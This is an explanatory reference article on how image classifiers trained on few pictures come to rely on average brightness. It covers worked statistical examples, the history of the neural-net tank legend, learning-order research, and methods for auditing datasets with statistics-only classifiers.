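# Brightness shortcuts in image classifiers trained on few images

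## What a brightness shortcut is

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list: tank or no tank, healthy or diseased, one species of beetle or another. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are large formulas with many adjustable numbers. Developers collect and label pictures, called the training set, and run a procedure that gradually adjusts the numbers until the formula's outputs agree with the labels. The rule for telling the classes apart comes from this procedure rather than from a person. A brightness shortcut arises when the training pictures of one class happen to be lighter on average than those of another and the trained network relies on that difference. It then sorts pictures by how light they are, although its developers wanted it to sort them by what they show.

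Developers test a trained network on labelled pictures kept out of training, usually a random fifth or so of the collection. This random-split test measures how well the network does on new pictures from the same pool. It detects overfitting, where a network has in effect memorised its training pictures and fails on others, but it doesn't detect a brightness shortcut. Random splitting puts light and dark pictures in both parts in about the same proportions, so any link between brightness and label in the training pictures is also present in the test pictures.

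*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to carry over to harder conditions. For image collections, this means a rule that works on pictures collected like the training data and fails when the collection conditions change. The paper's toy example uses pictures of stars and moons. The stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which are smaller, are always at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules separate the two perfectly, using shape, position or the number of white pixels. In a picture with only black and white pixels, the average brightness is the fraction of pixels that are white, so the counting rule is a brightness rule.

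All three rules pass a random-split test, and nothing in the training pictures shows which one the developers meant. The small network that Geirhos and colleagues trained had learned the position rule. They discovered this when they moved the shapes and accuracy dropped to chance. Varying the size of the shapes would have made the counting rule fail in the same way.

Real collections contain many such accidents. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) deals with the traces that cameras leave in pictures, and attributes the peculiarities of datasets to where, when and how people collected them. These peculiarities can be strong enough to tell apart two datasets built for much the same purpose.

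### Brightness and the other global statistics

A global image statistic is a number computed from all of an image's pixel values, regardless of their positions. For a grey image with N pixels, we write these values as x₁, …, x_N, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Image files usually store whole numbers from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 gives this scale. Four statistics matter most here.

- Mean brightness is the average pixel value: m = (1/N) Σ xᵢ.
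- Contrast, in its simplest form, is the standard deviation of the pixel values, that is, their typical distance from the mean: s = √[(1/N) Σ (xᵢ − m)²].
- Mean colour is the same average taken separately over the red, green and blue values of a colour picture, which gives three numbers: (m_R, m_G, m_B).
- The histogram divides the scale from 0 to 1 into bins and records the share of pixels in each: h_k = (number of pixels with a value in bin k) / N.

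Shuffling the pixels of a picture would leave all of these numbers unchanged but make the picture unrecognizable. A classifier that relies only on these numbers has no access to shape.

Augmentation means training on altered copies of the pictures while keeping their labels. Developers shift, crop, flip or slightly tint pictures, reasoning that a picture of a dog should still be labeled "dog" after these changes. Brightness augmentation randomly lightens or darkens the pictures. The additive form draws a random number b for each picture and replaces every xᵢ with xᵢ + b, which changes the mean from m to m + b and leaves the contrast at s. The multiplicative form draws a random factor c and replaces every xᵢ with c·xᵢ, which changes the mean to c·m and the contrast to c·s.

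Suppose a picture has a mean of 0.50 and a contrast of 0.20. Adding 0.10 raises the mean to 0.60 and leaves the contrast at 0.20. Multiplying by 1.2 gives the same mean but raises the contrast to 0.24. Multiplication also leaves a black pixel black, while addition turns it grey. In both forms, software cuts off values outside the range from 0 to 1, so a strong change destroys detail in the lightest or darkest areas and these formulas hold only approximately.

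### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Two classes have the same number of pictures. The mean brightness of a picture averages 0.45 in the dark class and 0.55 in the light class. Within each class, mean brightness follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a standard deviation, or spread, of 0.10.

The class gap, written d' and pronounced "dee-prime", is the difference between the two class averages divided by the spread within a class:

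d' = (0.55 − 0.45) / 0.10 = 1.

The best rule that uses brightness alone puts a threshold halfway, at 0.50, and classifies everything above it as light. The threshold is 0.05, or half a spread, below the light class's average, so the rule is right about a light-class picture unless its brightness is more than half a spread below that average.

Statisticians write Φ(z) for the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z spreads above its average. Φ(0) is 0.5, because half the curve lies below the middle, and Φ(1) is about 0.841. The curve is symmetrical, so the share lying *above* a point half a spread below the average is Φ(0.5), or 0.691. The dark class gives the same figure from the other side. In general the threshold lies d'/2 spreads from each average, and so

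accuracy from brightness alone = Φ(d'/2).

In the example this is 69.1 percent, where guessing would give 50. The same formula gives these values for other gaps:

| Class gap d' | Accuracy from brightness alone |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 59.9% |
| 1 | 69.1% |
| 2 | 84.1% |
| 3 | 93.3% |
| 4 | 97.7% |

The halfway threshold is the best one only because the classes are equally common and equally spread out.

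The rule's accuracy would remain 69.1 percent in a random-split test, apart from sampling variation. If a new site lit both classes alike, with every other number unchanged, accuracy would fall to 50 percent. If the new site instead reversed the lighting difference between the classes, accuracy would fall to 30.9 percent.

### The tank story

Teachers of machine learning have taught this idea for decades with a story about tanks. In a 2008 version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, US Army researchers had 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a network on half of each set, and it classified all of the other 100 correctly. The Pentagon ran its own tests and found the network no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to tell cloudy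 days from sunny days.

To have even odds of sorting 100 new photographs without a mistake, as the story requires, a brightness threshold must be right about 99.3 percent of the time on each. By the formula above, that takes a class gap of about 4.9 in the Gaussian model. This gap is huge, but it can come from a slight difference in light. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told a version of the story in Web of Stories' *Embarrassing mistakes in perceptron research*, an interview recorded in January 2011. In his version, the network is a perceptron, an early and simple kind, and the weather plays no part. Someone had developed the two rolls of film differently, so one set of pictures came out slightly darker, and the perceptron was measuring the total light. A difference of 0.02 on the brightness scale would give a gap of 5 if the spread within each roll were only 0.004.

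The story is possible, but it is unclear whether it happened. Jeff Kaufman's *Detecting Tanks* (2015) traced it to a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who called it a "legend" and cited no source. Hubert Dreyfus repeated it almost word for word in a book the same year but left out the word "legend". The fullest search is Gwern's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, which collects dozens of tellings and finds that they disagree on nearly everything, including the decade, the army, the number of photographs and how the shortcut was discovered. They also disagree on the weather, with the tanks in sun in the Dreyfus version and under cloud in Yudkowsky's. None of the tellings leads to a report of the experiment. Minsky named no institution or people, though in the same interview he described personally going through the data behind a similar mix-up involving scores of Bach chorales.

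The earliest trace of the idea is a comment that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled in a 2013 email to Yudkowsky. About half a century earlier, Fredkin had been in the audience at a meeting in Los Angeles where a speaker showed how a "random net" could learn to detect tanks in a picture of a field. Fredkin said that the picture with the tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day, and suggested that the net had learned only to tell bright from dim. He did not mention anyone checking this.

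Gwern thinks the talk was probably about the work of Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall at Philco-Ford, who published a paper in 1964 on recognising tanks in aerial photographs. If so, the suspicion was probably wrong. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method had worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, and neither he nor the 1964 paper mentions a failure. The group also processed its pictures with a Laplacian, which compares each pixel with its neighbours. Brightening every pixel by the same amount doesn't change these comparisons, and according to a 1962 project report, the operation removes the absolute brightness scale. This is strong evidence against the suspicion but not proof, because Gwern finds the 1964 paper's account of the step hard to follow.

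A later article by the same group, Harley, Kanal and Randall (1968, reprinted in Agrawala 1977, *Machine Recognition of Patterns*), supports the same conclusion. It describes a detector that examines a photograph through a window of 12 by 25 picture elements at each of about a million positions. The group allowed it one false alarm per hundred photographs. A rule that responded to sunshine would have raised alarms all over every sunny photograph, and nobody could have missed them. The group also insisted on testing with samples they had not used in the design, but this offers limited protection, because even independent samples from the same flight would share the same light.

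Fredkin's memory doesn't fully match this work, though. He remembered a random net that its makers trained, while Kanal and Randall calculated their weights by statistical methods, and the 1968 article argues that iterative training gained them nothing. The speaker Fredkin heard could have come from one of the other groups working on the same problem. The contents list of *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening*, a technical report on the CIA's website, includes an "Adaptive Learning Program" and experiments on tanks versus background. The origin of the story remains uncertain, but that doesn't make the failure any more likely to have happened. Gwern concludes that it probably never did, and also doubts that a modern network trained in the usual way would fail like this.

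The same mistake has been documented with cues other than brightness. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich on a project to recognise 54 classes of insects. The specimens sat in vials of alcohol, in boxes sorted by class, and student workers photographed one box at a time. The bubbles that formed in the alcohol differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influence the output, showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. A lamp that dimmed over the week would have produced a brightness shortcut in the same way.

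### When brightness is real evidence

Sometimes brightness belongs to the thing the classifier is supposed to recognise. A CT scanner measures how strongly each point in the body absorbs X-rays and reports it in Hounsfield units:

HU = 1000 × (μ − μ_water) / (μ_water − μ_air),

where μ is the absorption at that point. Water comes out at 0 and air at −1000. Fat lies around −100, and spongy bone between 300 and 400. In the finished picture these values become shades of grey, so a lighter patch is denser tissue. Doctors rely on this directly: an adrenal tumour that measures below 10 units is rather fatty and almost certainly benign. A network that used the same cue would be doing its job, and brightness augmentation would be teaching it to ignore a measurement.

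The size of the class gap doesn't show whether the difference in brightness comes from the lamps or from the tissue, because a gap of 1 gives 69.1 percent in either case. A bigger gap wouldn't show this either. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) argues that even a perfect correlation can be spurious. The important questions are why brightness correlates with the label and whether it will still do so where people use the classifier.

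Those are two criteria, and they can give different answers. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) observes that the field still has no single formal definition of a shortcut feature. Under one definition it describes, a feature is a shortcut if its link with the label is not causal, and is therefore unreliable once the process that generates the data changes. Dermatologists sometimes mark a suspicious mole with purple ink, and Winkler and colleagues found in 2019 that adding such marks made a commercial skin cancer classifier more likely to call a lesion malignant. Ink does not cause cancer, so it is a shortcut under the causal definition. But Gwern points out that the ink records a doctor's worry, which is real information, and that it will keep helping as long as doctors mark moles in the same way. Under the definition based on collection conditions,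 the ink becomes a shortcut when the classifier is used at a clinic where doctors mark moles differently. Only a trial in several hospitals, with follow-up of the patients, would show how much harm that does.

CT scans need the same care, because the density of a tumour is different from the mean brightness of the whole picture. Air is the darkest thing in a scan, so a hospital that leaves more air around its patients will produce darker pictures on average. If that hospital also treats more of the serious cases, mean brightness will predict the diagnosis without measuring any relevant tissue.

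## Why networks learn average brightness early

A classifier can pass a random-split test with any rule that fits the collection, so the training procedure determines whether it learns a brightness rule or a shape rule. Most image classifiers learn by some form of stochastic gradient descent. The network starts with random weights (its adjustable numbers). At each step, it computes its outputs for a small batch of training pictures, and the training procedure shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error on that batch. A long training run takes tens of thousands of steps. Networks of very different designs learn to use the statistics of their pictures in much the same order, and differences in average brightness are among the first they can use.

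### The order of learning in a single neuron

*Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2023) derives this order for a single neuron, the smallest possible network. The neuron multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the products, and assigns a class by the sign of the sum w·x. In the paper, the neuron also passes the sum through an S-shaped function. This section omits that function because the first two stages of learning are the same without it and the algebra is shorter.

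Label the two classes y = +1 and y = −1, and suppose they are equally common. Subtract the average training picture from every picture, so that the pixel values centre on zero. Training reduces the average of (y − w·x)², and each step changes the weights by an amount proportional to

E[y x] − C w,

where E stands for the average over the training pictures and C is the table of average products xᵢxⱼ for every pair of pixels.

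If the weights start close to zero, C w is negligible and only E[y x] matters. Write a₊ and a₋ for the average pictures of the two classes and g for their difference, a₊ − a₋. Half the pictures have y = +1 and half have y = −1, so

E[y x] = ½a₊ − ½a₋ = ½g.

The first weights therefore point along the difference between the class means. Displayed as a picture, they would look like the average picture of one class minus the average picture of the other.

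As the weights grow, C w begins to count, and learning settles when C w = ½g. The table C has two parts. One is the within-class covariance V, which records how pixels vary together among pictures of the same class. The other comes from the difference between the classes:

C = V + ¼ g gᵀ,

where g gᵀ is the table of products gᵢgⱼ. Multiplying g gᵀ by any w gives a multiple of g, so V w must be a multiple of g too, and therefore

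w ∝ V⁻¹ g.

Statisticians call this rule Fisher's linear discriminant. It uses the same difference of means but gives less weight to anything that varies widely within a class.

With the S-shaped function, a third stage follows in which the weights also reflect statistics beyond means and covariances. Refinetti and colleagues observed all three stages on artificial data in which each class fills a rectangle. The neuron's boundary between the classes turned as the weights came to reflect more of the data's statistics, but it stayed a straight line, so the rule never became more complicated.

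### What the order means for brightness

Suppose that one class is brighter than the other by δ at every one of d pixels. (This d is a count of pixels and has nothing to do with the class gap d'.) Then g contains δ in all d places, and its length is

√(δ² + δ² + … + δ²) = δ√d.

A greyscale picture of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 1,024 pixels, so a brightness difference of 0.02 in every pixel gives a difference vector of length 0.02 × √d = 0.64. A distinctive mark covering 6 by 6 pixels would have to differ by about 0.11 in each pixel to give the same length.

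The class gap doesn't grow with d. A lamp brightens all the pixels of a picture together, so variations in lighting within a class add up over the pixels just as the difference between the classes does. In the earlier worked example, the distance between the class averages and the spread were both 0.10. Multiplying by 32 raises both to 3.2, so the gap stays at 1. The raw size of the signal does grow, and the first stage of learning depends only on that size.

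Suppose the same pictures also contain a faint pattern that really belongs to one class. The neuron's measurement of the pattern differs by 0.4 between the classes and has a spread of 0.2, independent of brightness. The difference is twice the spread, so the pattern alone would give 84.1 percent accuracy, against 69.1 percent for brightness alone. The first-stage weights on brightness and the pattern are in the ratio of their mean differences, 3.2 to 0.4, whereas Fisher's rule weights each cue by its difference divided by the square of its spread.

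| Stage | Weight on brightness | Weight on pattern | Accuracy, original lighting | Accuracy, both classes lit alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 3.2 | 0.4 | 69.4% | 50.3% |
| After correction | 0.31 | 10 | 86.8% | 81.4% |

In the first stage, the neuron effectively measures brightness, even though the pattern is a better cue and is present from the start. After the correction, it relies mostly on the pattern but still uses brightness a little. This is appropriate if the lighting difference is permanent, but it causes accuracy to fall below 84.1 percent when the difference disappears.

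The two weights also settle at different speeds, because the term C w acts faster on quantities that vary more. With these numbers, the weight on brightness levels off more than a hundred times sooner than the weight on the pattern. It then falls by almost half as the weight on the pattern grows. If training stopped early, the classifier would rely mostly on brightness.

Most of the variation in real photographs also comes from gradual changes in brightness. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (Batterman and Woodward, 2025) describes photographs that Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek took of trees, rocks and a stream. The strength of the variation fell off roughly as the inverse square of spatial frequency, which measures how rapidly brightness changes across the picture. Most of the variation is therefore at low frequencies, and average brightness is the lowest-frequency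 component. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025), a theoretical study of linear regression, links the simplicity of a misleading feature to the largest eigenvalue of its covariance, which is the amount of variation in the direction where the feature varies most. By that measure, average brightness is among the simplest image features.

Researchers also use "low frequency" to describe functions whose output changes slowly as the input changes. Several studies find that networks learn such functions first, a tendency called spectral bias. Frequency here is a property of the function the network learns, not of the images, so spectral bias doesn't by itself imply that networks learn the blurry parts of images first.

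### Evidence from full-sized networks

The derivation doesn't carry over even to a network with two layers, so Refinetti and colleagues tested larger networks by experiment. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs with 50,000 training pictures in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. For each class, they computed the mean and covariance of the pixels and generated artificial pictures from a Gaussian distribution with those values. The artificial pictures match the real ones only in the average value of each pixel and the relations between pairs of pixels. To a person, they look nothing like cats or ships.

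They then trained two copies of ResNet18, a widely used 18-layer network, from the same starting weights, one on the real pictures and the other on the Gaussian copies. They tested both on real pictures, and the accuracy was the same for about the first 50 steps. Everything useful that the network had learned from real pictures by then was also available in the means and covariances. Training on more realistic copies from two kinds of image generator matched training on real pictures for longer, about 1,000 steps with one and 2,000 with the other.

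Fifty steps with batches of 128 pictures cover only about an eighth of one pass through the training set, and the full run had 200 passes. The Gaussian copies also contain much more than average brightness, since they keep a separate mean for every pixel and colour and a covariance for every pair of these values. The experiment therefore supports the general order of learning, but doesn't show that networks learn average brightness before the other statistics in the copies.

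Networks of several designs learn in this order. Refinetti and colleagues found it in a simple two-layer network, two other convolutional networks (which slide small filters across the picture) and a vision transformer (which cuts the picture into patches and relates them to one another). They also found it in a ResNet18 already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, though that network went through the stages faster. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports a similar order in networks that learn to remove noise from images, which began to use relations beyond pairs of pixels only after about 1,000 steps.

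Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment by training networks on real pictures and testing them on edited ones throughout training. One edit replaces the value at each pixel position with the value of the same rank at that position in another class. For example, a pixel that is brighter than 70 percent of the dog pictures at that position gets the value that is brighter than 70 percent of the goldfish pictures there. In the paper's example, a Pekinese edited towards the goldfish class is still obviously a dog, but the grass is slightly darker and its fur has a reddish tint.

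On CIFAR-10, networks tended to give pictures whose means had been edited to match a target class that class's label between roughly step 16 and step 4,096, with a peak around step 512. When another edit changed the covariances as well as the means, ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, chose the target class for more than 40 percent of the pictures after 1,024 steps. Random guessing would give 10 percent, and a network that ignored the edit would give far less, since it would choose the original class. The effect later faded, and by the end of the 65,536 steps networks often chose the target class for less than 10 percent of the pictures. Small and large versions of the same network behaved almost identically.

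This is more direct evidence than the Gaussian copies, because changing the statistics changes the network's answer. It also shows that early reliance on those statistics need not last. However, CIFAR-10 has no strong lighting difference planted between its classes, and a network that uses only means and covariances misclassifies many of the photographs, so it can still reduce its error a great deal by learning shapes.

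Networks can also learn average brightness early only if it differs between classes. For SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, Belrose and colleagues generated images that matched each digit's pixel averages but little else, and no network ever classified them better than chance. They suggest that the colours, fonts and backgrounds vary so much that the average picture of a "3" hardly differs from that of an "8". By the same reasoning, if lighting were well mixed across classes, a network would have no brightness difference to learn in its first steps.

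No full theory yet explains why deep networks follow this order. According to Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, researchers studying such preferences for simple rules are still assembling the pieces that an explanation would need.

### Predictivity and availability

A network can learn a cue early without still relying on it at the end of training. In the invented example, the neuron's final rule correctly accounted for how reliable each cue was. Multiplying all the brightness values by ten would make the brightness weight under Fisher's rule ten times smaller and leave the decisions unchanged, but deep networks don't correct their weights this precisely.

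*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties of a feature, predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how often the feature alone gives the right label. For a feature with a Gaussian spread, it equals Φ(d'/2), the formula for accuracy from brightness alone. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the picture. Amplification raises it by making the feature's values larger or repeating them in many places, and nesting lowers it by applying layers of nonlinear transformation to the feature.

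In one study, researchers trained networks on 3,200 artificial examples with two features in 100-dimensional inputs. When both features were right 90 percent of the time, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on a less accurate feature, for instance one that was right 85 percent of the time but amplified 64 times as much as the other. Linear models showed little of this bias. A single layer of nonlinear units was enough to create it, and deeper networks showed more of it.

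They also proved a version of this for very wide two-layer networks. These networks are more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplification and class separation. For uniform brightness, this product is half of δ√d, the same quantity that governs the neuron's first steps. The proof assumes that each class is tightly bunched, which isn't true at a brightness gap of 1, so it supports the direction of the effect more than its size.

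A simple way to amplify a cue in a picture is to make it cover more area. Hermann and colleagues drew a coloured circle and a coloured square on each picture, made the colours of both predict the label, and varied their sizes. ResNet18 relied more on the larger shape, even when its colour was the less reliable cue. They then tested Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background, land or water, tends to match the type of bird. On pictures where the background contradicted the bird, accuracy rose when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of background or took the colour out of it. A difference in average brightness covers every pixel, which is the largest area possible. They did not test brightness separately, but their results suggest that it is highly available.

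A very predictive shortcut can also suppress other learning. Hermann and colleagues describe an analysis by Mohammad Pezeshki and others (2021) in which a network learns only some of the predictive features during training and does not learn the rest. The single neuron gives a hint of this, because its weights change in proportion to the remaining error, y − w·x. A brightness rule that is right 98 percent of the time leaves little error from which to learn a shape.

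### Network type and learning rate

Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, planted shortcuts in images. In one version, they put a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels in a different place for each class. In the other, they changed the brightness of one region according to the class. They trained networks on the altered images and compared accuracy on test images with and without the cue. A large difference means the network depends on the cue.

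In tests of the position cue on four standard datasets, networks scored almost perfectly with the patch and much worse without it. Vision transformers depended on the patch most, then plain fully connected networks, then convolutional networks. Transformers usually receive a code for the position of each image patch. Without this code they came close to the convolutional networks, though this detail is uncertain, since the paper's abstract says almost the opposite. The ranking can't safely be applied to average brightness, because Suhail and colleagues compared network types only for the position cue, and their brightness cue was confined to one region. A position code should matter much less for a cue that is the same across the whole image.

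They also found that higher learning rates, meaning larger changes at each step, increased dependence on the planted cue. They attribute this to fast training settling on whatever is easiest to learn. In an earlier version of the work, also titled *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) report that longer training increased the dependence too.

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found the reverse in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. Across many datasets and several types of network, higher learning rates made networks depend less on the shortcut, until training broke down. The results probably differ because of the data. Suhail and colleagues made the patch always agree with the label, whereas in the main artificial datasets of Barsbey and colleagues, the shortcut was wrong for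 2.5 to 10 percent of the training pictures.

These exceptions matter because of how training measures error. The usual measure, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct label, so a confident mistake adds far more to the error than a hesitant one. Barsbey and colleagues argue that high learning rates make the network confident early, while it still follows the shortcut. Suppose one picture in ten contradicts the shortcut. If the network gives the shortcut's answer a probability of 73 percent, the contradicting pictures account for about 32 percent of the total error. At 99.3 percent, they account for about 99 percent of it, and nearly all the pressure on the weights is away from the shortcut. If no picture contradicts the shortcut, the error does not push the weights away from it.

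The number of exceptions to a brightness shortcut depends on the brightness gap. With a gap of 1, the best brightness rule misclassifies 31 percent of the training pictures, which leaves many exceptions. With a gap of 4, it misclassifies 2.3 percent, or about two pictures in a collection of a hundred, and a large network can memorise those.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* describes networks that learned the colour of digits quickly and relied mainly on their shape only later. Smaller batches, which make each training step more random, reduced the bias towards colour, but randomness in the data could keep the shortcut dominant.

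### Why few training images make it worse

Average brightness is a single number, and a few dozen pictures are enough to estimate which class is brighter. A shape usually appears as many small differences across many pixels, and the network has to estimate all of them from the same few dozen pictures. The following calculation, which is this reference's own illustration, applies the neuron's first-stage rule to a limited number of pictures.

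Suppose there are n training pictures per class and a cue spread over d dimensions, which vary independently and are each measured in units of their standard deviation within a class. The true class averages differ by a vector g of length Δ, so a learner using the exact g would have a class gap of Δ. A real learner has to estimate g from the training pictures. The average of n pictures has an error variance of 1/n in each dimension, so the difference between two such averages has an error variance of 2/n.

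Now use the estimated difference as the weights. Along that direction the class averages lie Δ² apart, on average. The spread within a class equals the length of the estimate, whose square averages Δ² + 2d/n, because every one of the d dimensions adds its own error. Dividing one by the other gives

effective gap ≈ Δ² / √(Δ² + 2d/n).

For Δ = 2 and d = 1,000, the accuracy Φ(effective gap / 2) is as follows.

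| Pictures per class (n) | Effective gap | Accuracy from the spread-out cue |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.28 | 55.6% |
| 30 | 0.48 | 59.4% |
| 100 | 0.82 | 65.8% |
| 300 | 1.22 | 73.0% |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 79.3% |
| 10,000 | 1.95 | 83.5% |
| No limit | 2 | 84.1% |

A brightness cue with a gap of 1 gives about 69 percent accuracy in every row. It is almost ten points more accurate than the better cue with 30 pictures per class, and ten points less accurate with 1,000. Applying the same formula to brightness, with d = 1, gives a crossover at n = 164. Treating the direction of the brightness difference as known, which is more exact for a single number, gives n = 167.

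Using both cues doesn't solve the problem when n is small. If the weights follow the estimated differences in all 1,001 dimensions, accuracy at n = 30 is 61.6 percent, because the errors in a thousand dimensions outweigh the one good measurement. A developer who compared models on a random-split test would correctly find that the pure brightness rule did better.

For a brightness gap b smaller than Δ, the crossover lies at about

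n = 2d b² / [Δ²(Δ² − b²)].

The crossover depends strongly on the brightness gap and the number of dimensions. Raising the gap from 1 to 1.5 moves the crossover from 167 to 643 pictures per class. With the gap at 1, reducing the number of dimensions from 1,000 to 100 lowers it to 17. If b is as large as Δ, brightness does better at any n.

The calculation assumes Gaussian classes, a correctly placed threshold, independent dimensions and independent pictures. Twenty frames from one video provide far less information than twenty independent pictures. The calculation also assumes that the learner starts with no information about which dimensions matter. A convolutional network's design builds in some information about images, and a pretrained encoder (a network trained earlier on a large image collection and reused to turn images into features) contains much more. The calculation also treats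 the brightness gap as a fixed property of the collection and leaves out differences in brightness that arise by chance in small samples.

A result on a different task, the XOR problem, supports the same conclusion. In this problem, the label depends on whether two yes-or-no inputs agree, so neither input predicts the label alone and both classes have the same mean. Earlier theory showed that a two-layer network can learn this rule from a number of examples that grows only slightly faster than the number of input dimensions. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that the network needs more examples than this to learn the rule when the data also contain a simple linear shortcut.

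The closest measurements come from Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They trained small fully connected networks to classify handwritten digits as below 5 or not. A digit's shape always indicated the right answer, and its colour did so in 75 percent of the pictures. Networks trained on few digits relied on colour, and the reliance shifted gradually to shape as the number of training digits increased.

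Their explanation treats learning as compression. The cost of a rule is the number of bits needed to describe the rule itself, plus the bits needed to correct its mistakes on N pictures. A simple rule is cheap to describe, but its corrections grow with N. The learner should therefore switch when

N = (extra bits to describe the shape rule) / (bits that it saves per picture).

A colour rule that is right 75 percent of the time leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label, while the shape rule leaves none. If the shape rule took 500 more bits to describe than the colour rule (an invented figure), the switch from colour to shape would come at about 617 pictures, when the bits saved on labels would make up for the longer description.

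Marty and colleagues estimated the actual description lengths by training networks on one cue at a time and adding up the excess error they made before learning it. Across their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. "Simple" in this theory largely means "learnable from few examples", so it isn't surprising that networks rely on simple cues when examples are few. The theory's achievement is to use how fast networks learn each cue alone to predict when they will switch between cues if both are present.

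More pictures don't always help, however. In another experiment, colour by itself was uninformative, shape predicted the label correctly 85 percent of the time, and a column of pixels at the edge held one of many patterns that showed which of two sources the picture came from. Colour and source together determined the label exactly. Networks relied most on shape when trained on an intermediate number of pictures, and switched to the patterns when trained on more. A larger collection can therefore stop a network from relying on average brightness but still teach it to rely on patterns specific to a particular camera.

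The small-data claim therefore rests on measurements involving colour in handwritten digits and on one measurement by Refinetti and colleagues involving their single neuron. With few examples, that neuron did equally well whether it had trained on the real data or on a Gaussian copy. Extending the claim to average brightness in photographs is a reasonable inference, because brightness is at least as simple as colour and covers the whole picture. However, the crossover at 164 pictures comes from the invented example, and none of these experiments measured where it lies for a real collection.

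## Measuring how well brightness alone predicts the label

Developers can measure the brightness gap in a real collection before they train a network on it. They compute a few statistics for each picture and plot them by class. They then train a statistics-only classifier, a simple model that receives only these numbers, and shuffle the labels to find out how often chance would produce the same accuracy. After training the network, they compare its accuracy with the statistics-only classifier's.

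### Choosing and plotting the statistics

A short list of features is enough: mean brightness, contrast, the mean red, green and blue values, and the shares of almost black and almost white pixels. Width, height and file size don't measure brightness, but they belong on the list too because they often differ between sources, and resizing can leave traces of them in the picture.

The class gap d' can miss a difference that is obvious when both classes' brightness histograms are drawn on the same axes. Suppose two people each took half the pictures of one beetle species, with mean brightness near 0.3 in one person's pictures and near 0.7 in the other's, while all the pictures of another species are near 0.5. Both species average 0.5, so d' is 0, but a rule with two thresholds separates them almost perfectly.

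### Training a classifier on the statistics

Logistic regression is a natural first choice. It multiplies each statistic by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability for each class. Decision trees, which apply one threshold after another, can also handle the two clumps of beetle pictures.

Looking at one statistic at a time isn't enough, because small gaps add up. In the Gaussian model, if the statistics vary independently within each class, the best weighted sum has a gap of

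d'_combined = √(d'₁² + d'₂² + …).

Three statistics with a gap of 0.6 each give 61.8 percent accuracy alone. Together they have a gap of 1.04 and give 69.8 percent.

When two statistics vary together, testing each one alone can miss a cue almost completely. Mean red and mean blue both rise in strong light. Suppose their correlation within each class is 0.95, and the lamp used for one class is slightly redder, so that the classes differ by 0.3 standard deviations in red and not at all in blue. Red alone predicts the label correctly 56 percent of the time, and blue alone 50 percent. Subtracting one from the other cancels most of the variation in lighting and leaves the tint, and the best combination of the two is correct about 68 percent of the time.

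The list should stay short because the classifier has to learn a weight for every statistic. With 30 training pictures per class and a true combined gap of 1, the earlier formula for small training sets gives a difference-of-means rule 65.7 percent accuracy with 8 independent statistics. With 255, one for almost every shade of grey, it gives only 54.7 percent.

Developers should measure accuracy by cross-validation. They divide the pictures into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. With very few pictures, they can hold out one picture at a time. *Image Statistics and the Representation of Material Properties in the Visual Cortex* describes a classifier that was trained on 41 of 42 images and tested on the remaining one, once for each image.

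Unequal class sizes can make a useless classifier look accurate. In *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026) trained four types of network on eight collections of plant photographs, then tested them on patches of 20 by 20 pixels from the corners and centre of each test picture. The patches were mostly background. Average accuracy was above random guessing in six of the eight collections. For DeepWeeds, which has nine classes, it was 51.7 percent, against 11.1 percent for guessing.

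However, when Dalal and colleagues gave every DeepWeeds class equal weight, the networks correctly labelled an average of only about 11 percent of the pictures in each class, which is what a network would score by always giving the same answer. Accuracy also fell to about the level of guessing on a test set with equal numbers of pictures from each class. For OpenSprayer, a two-class collection of weed photographs, accuracy on the patches stayed well above 50 percent after balancing, so the backgrounds contained a real cue. That cue may not have been brightness, since the patches also had colour and texture.

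An audit should report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies within each class. With two classes, a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50 percent on this measure, however unequal the class sizes are.

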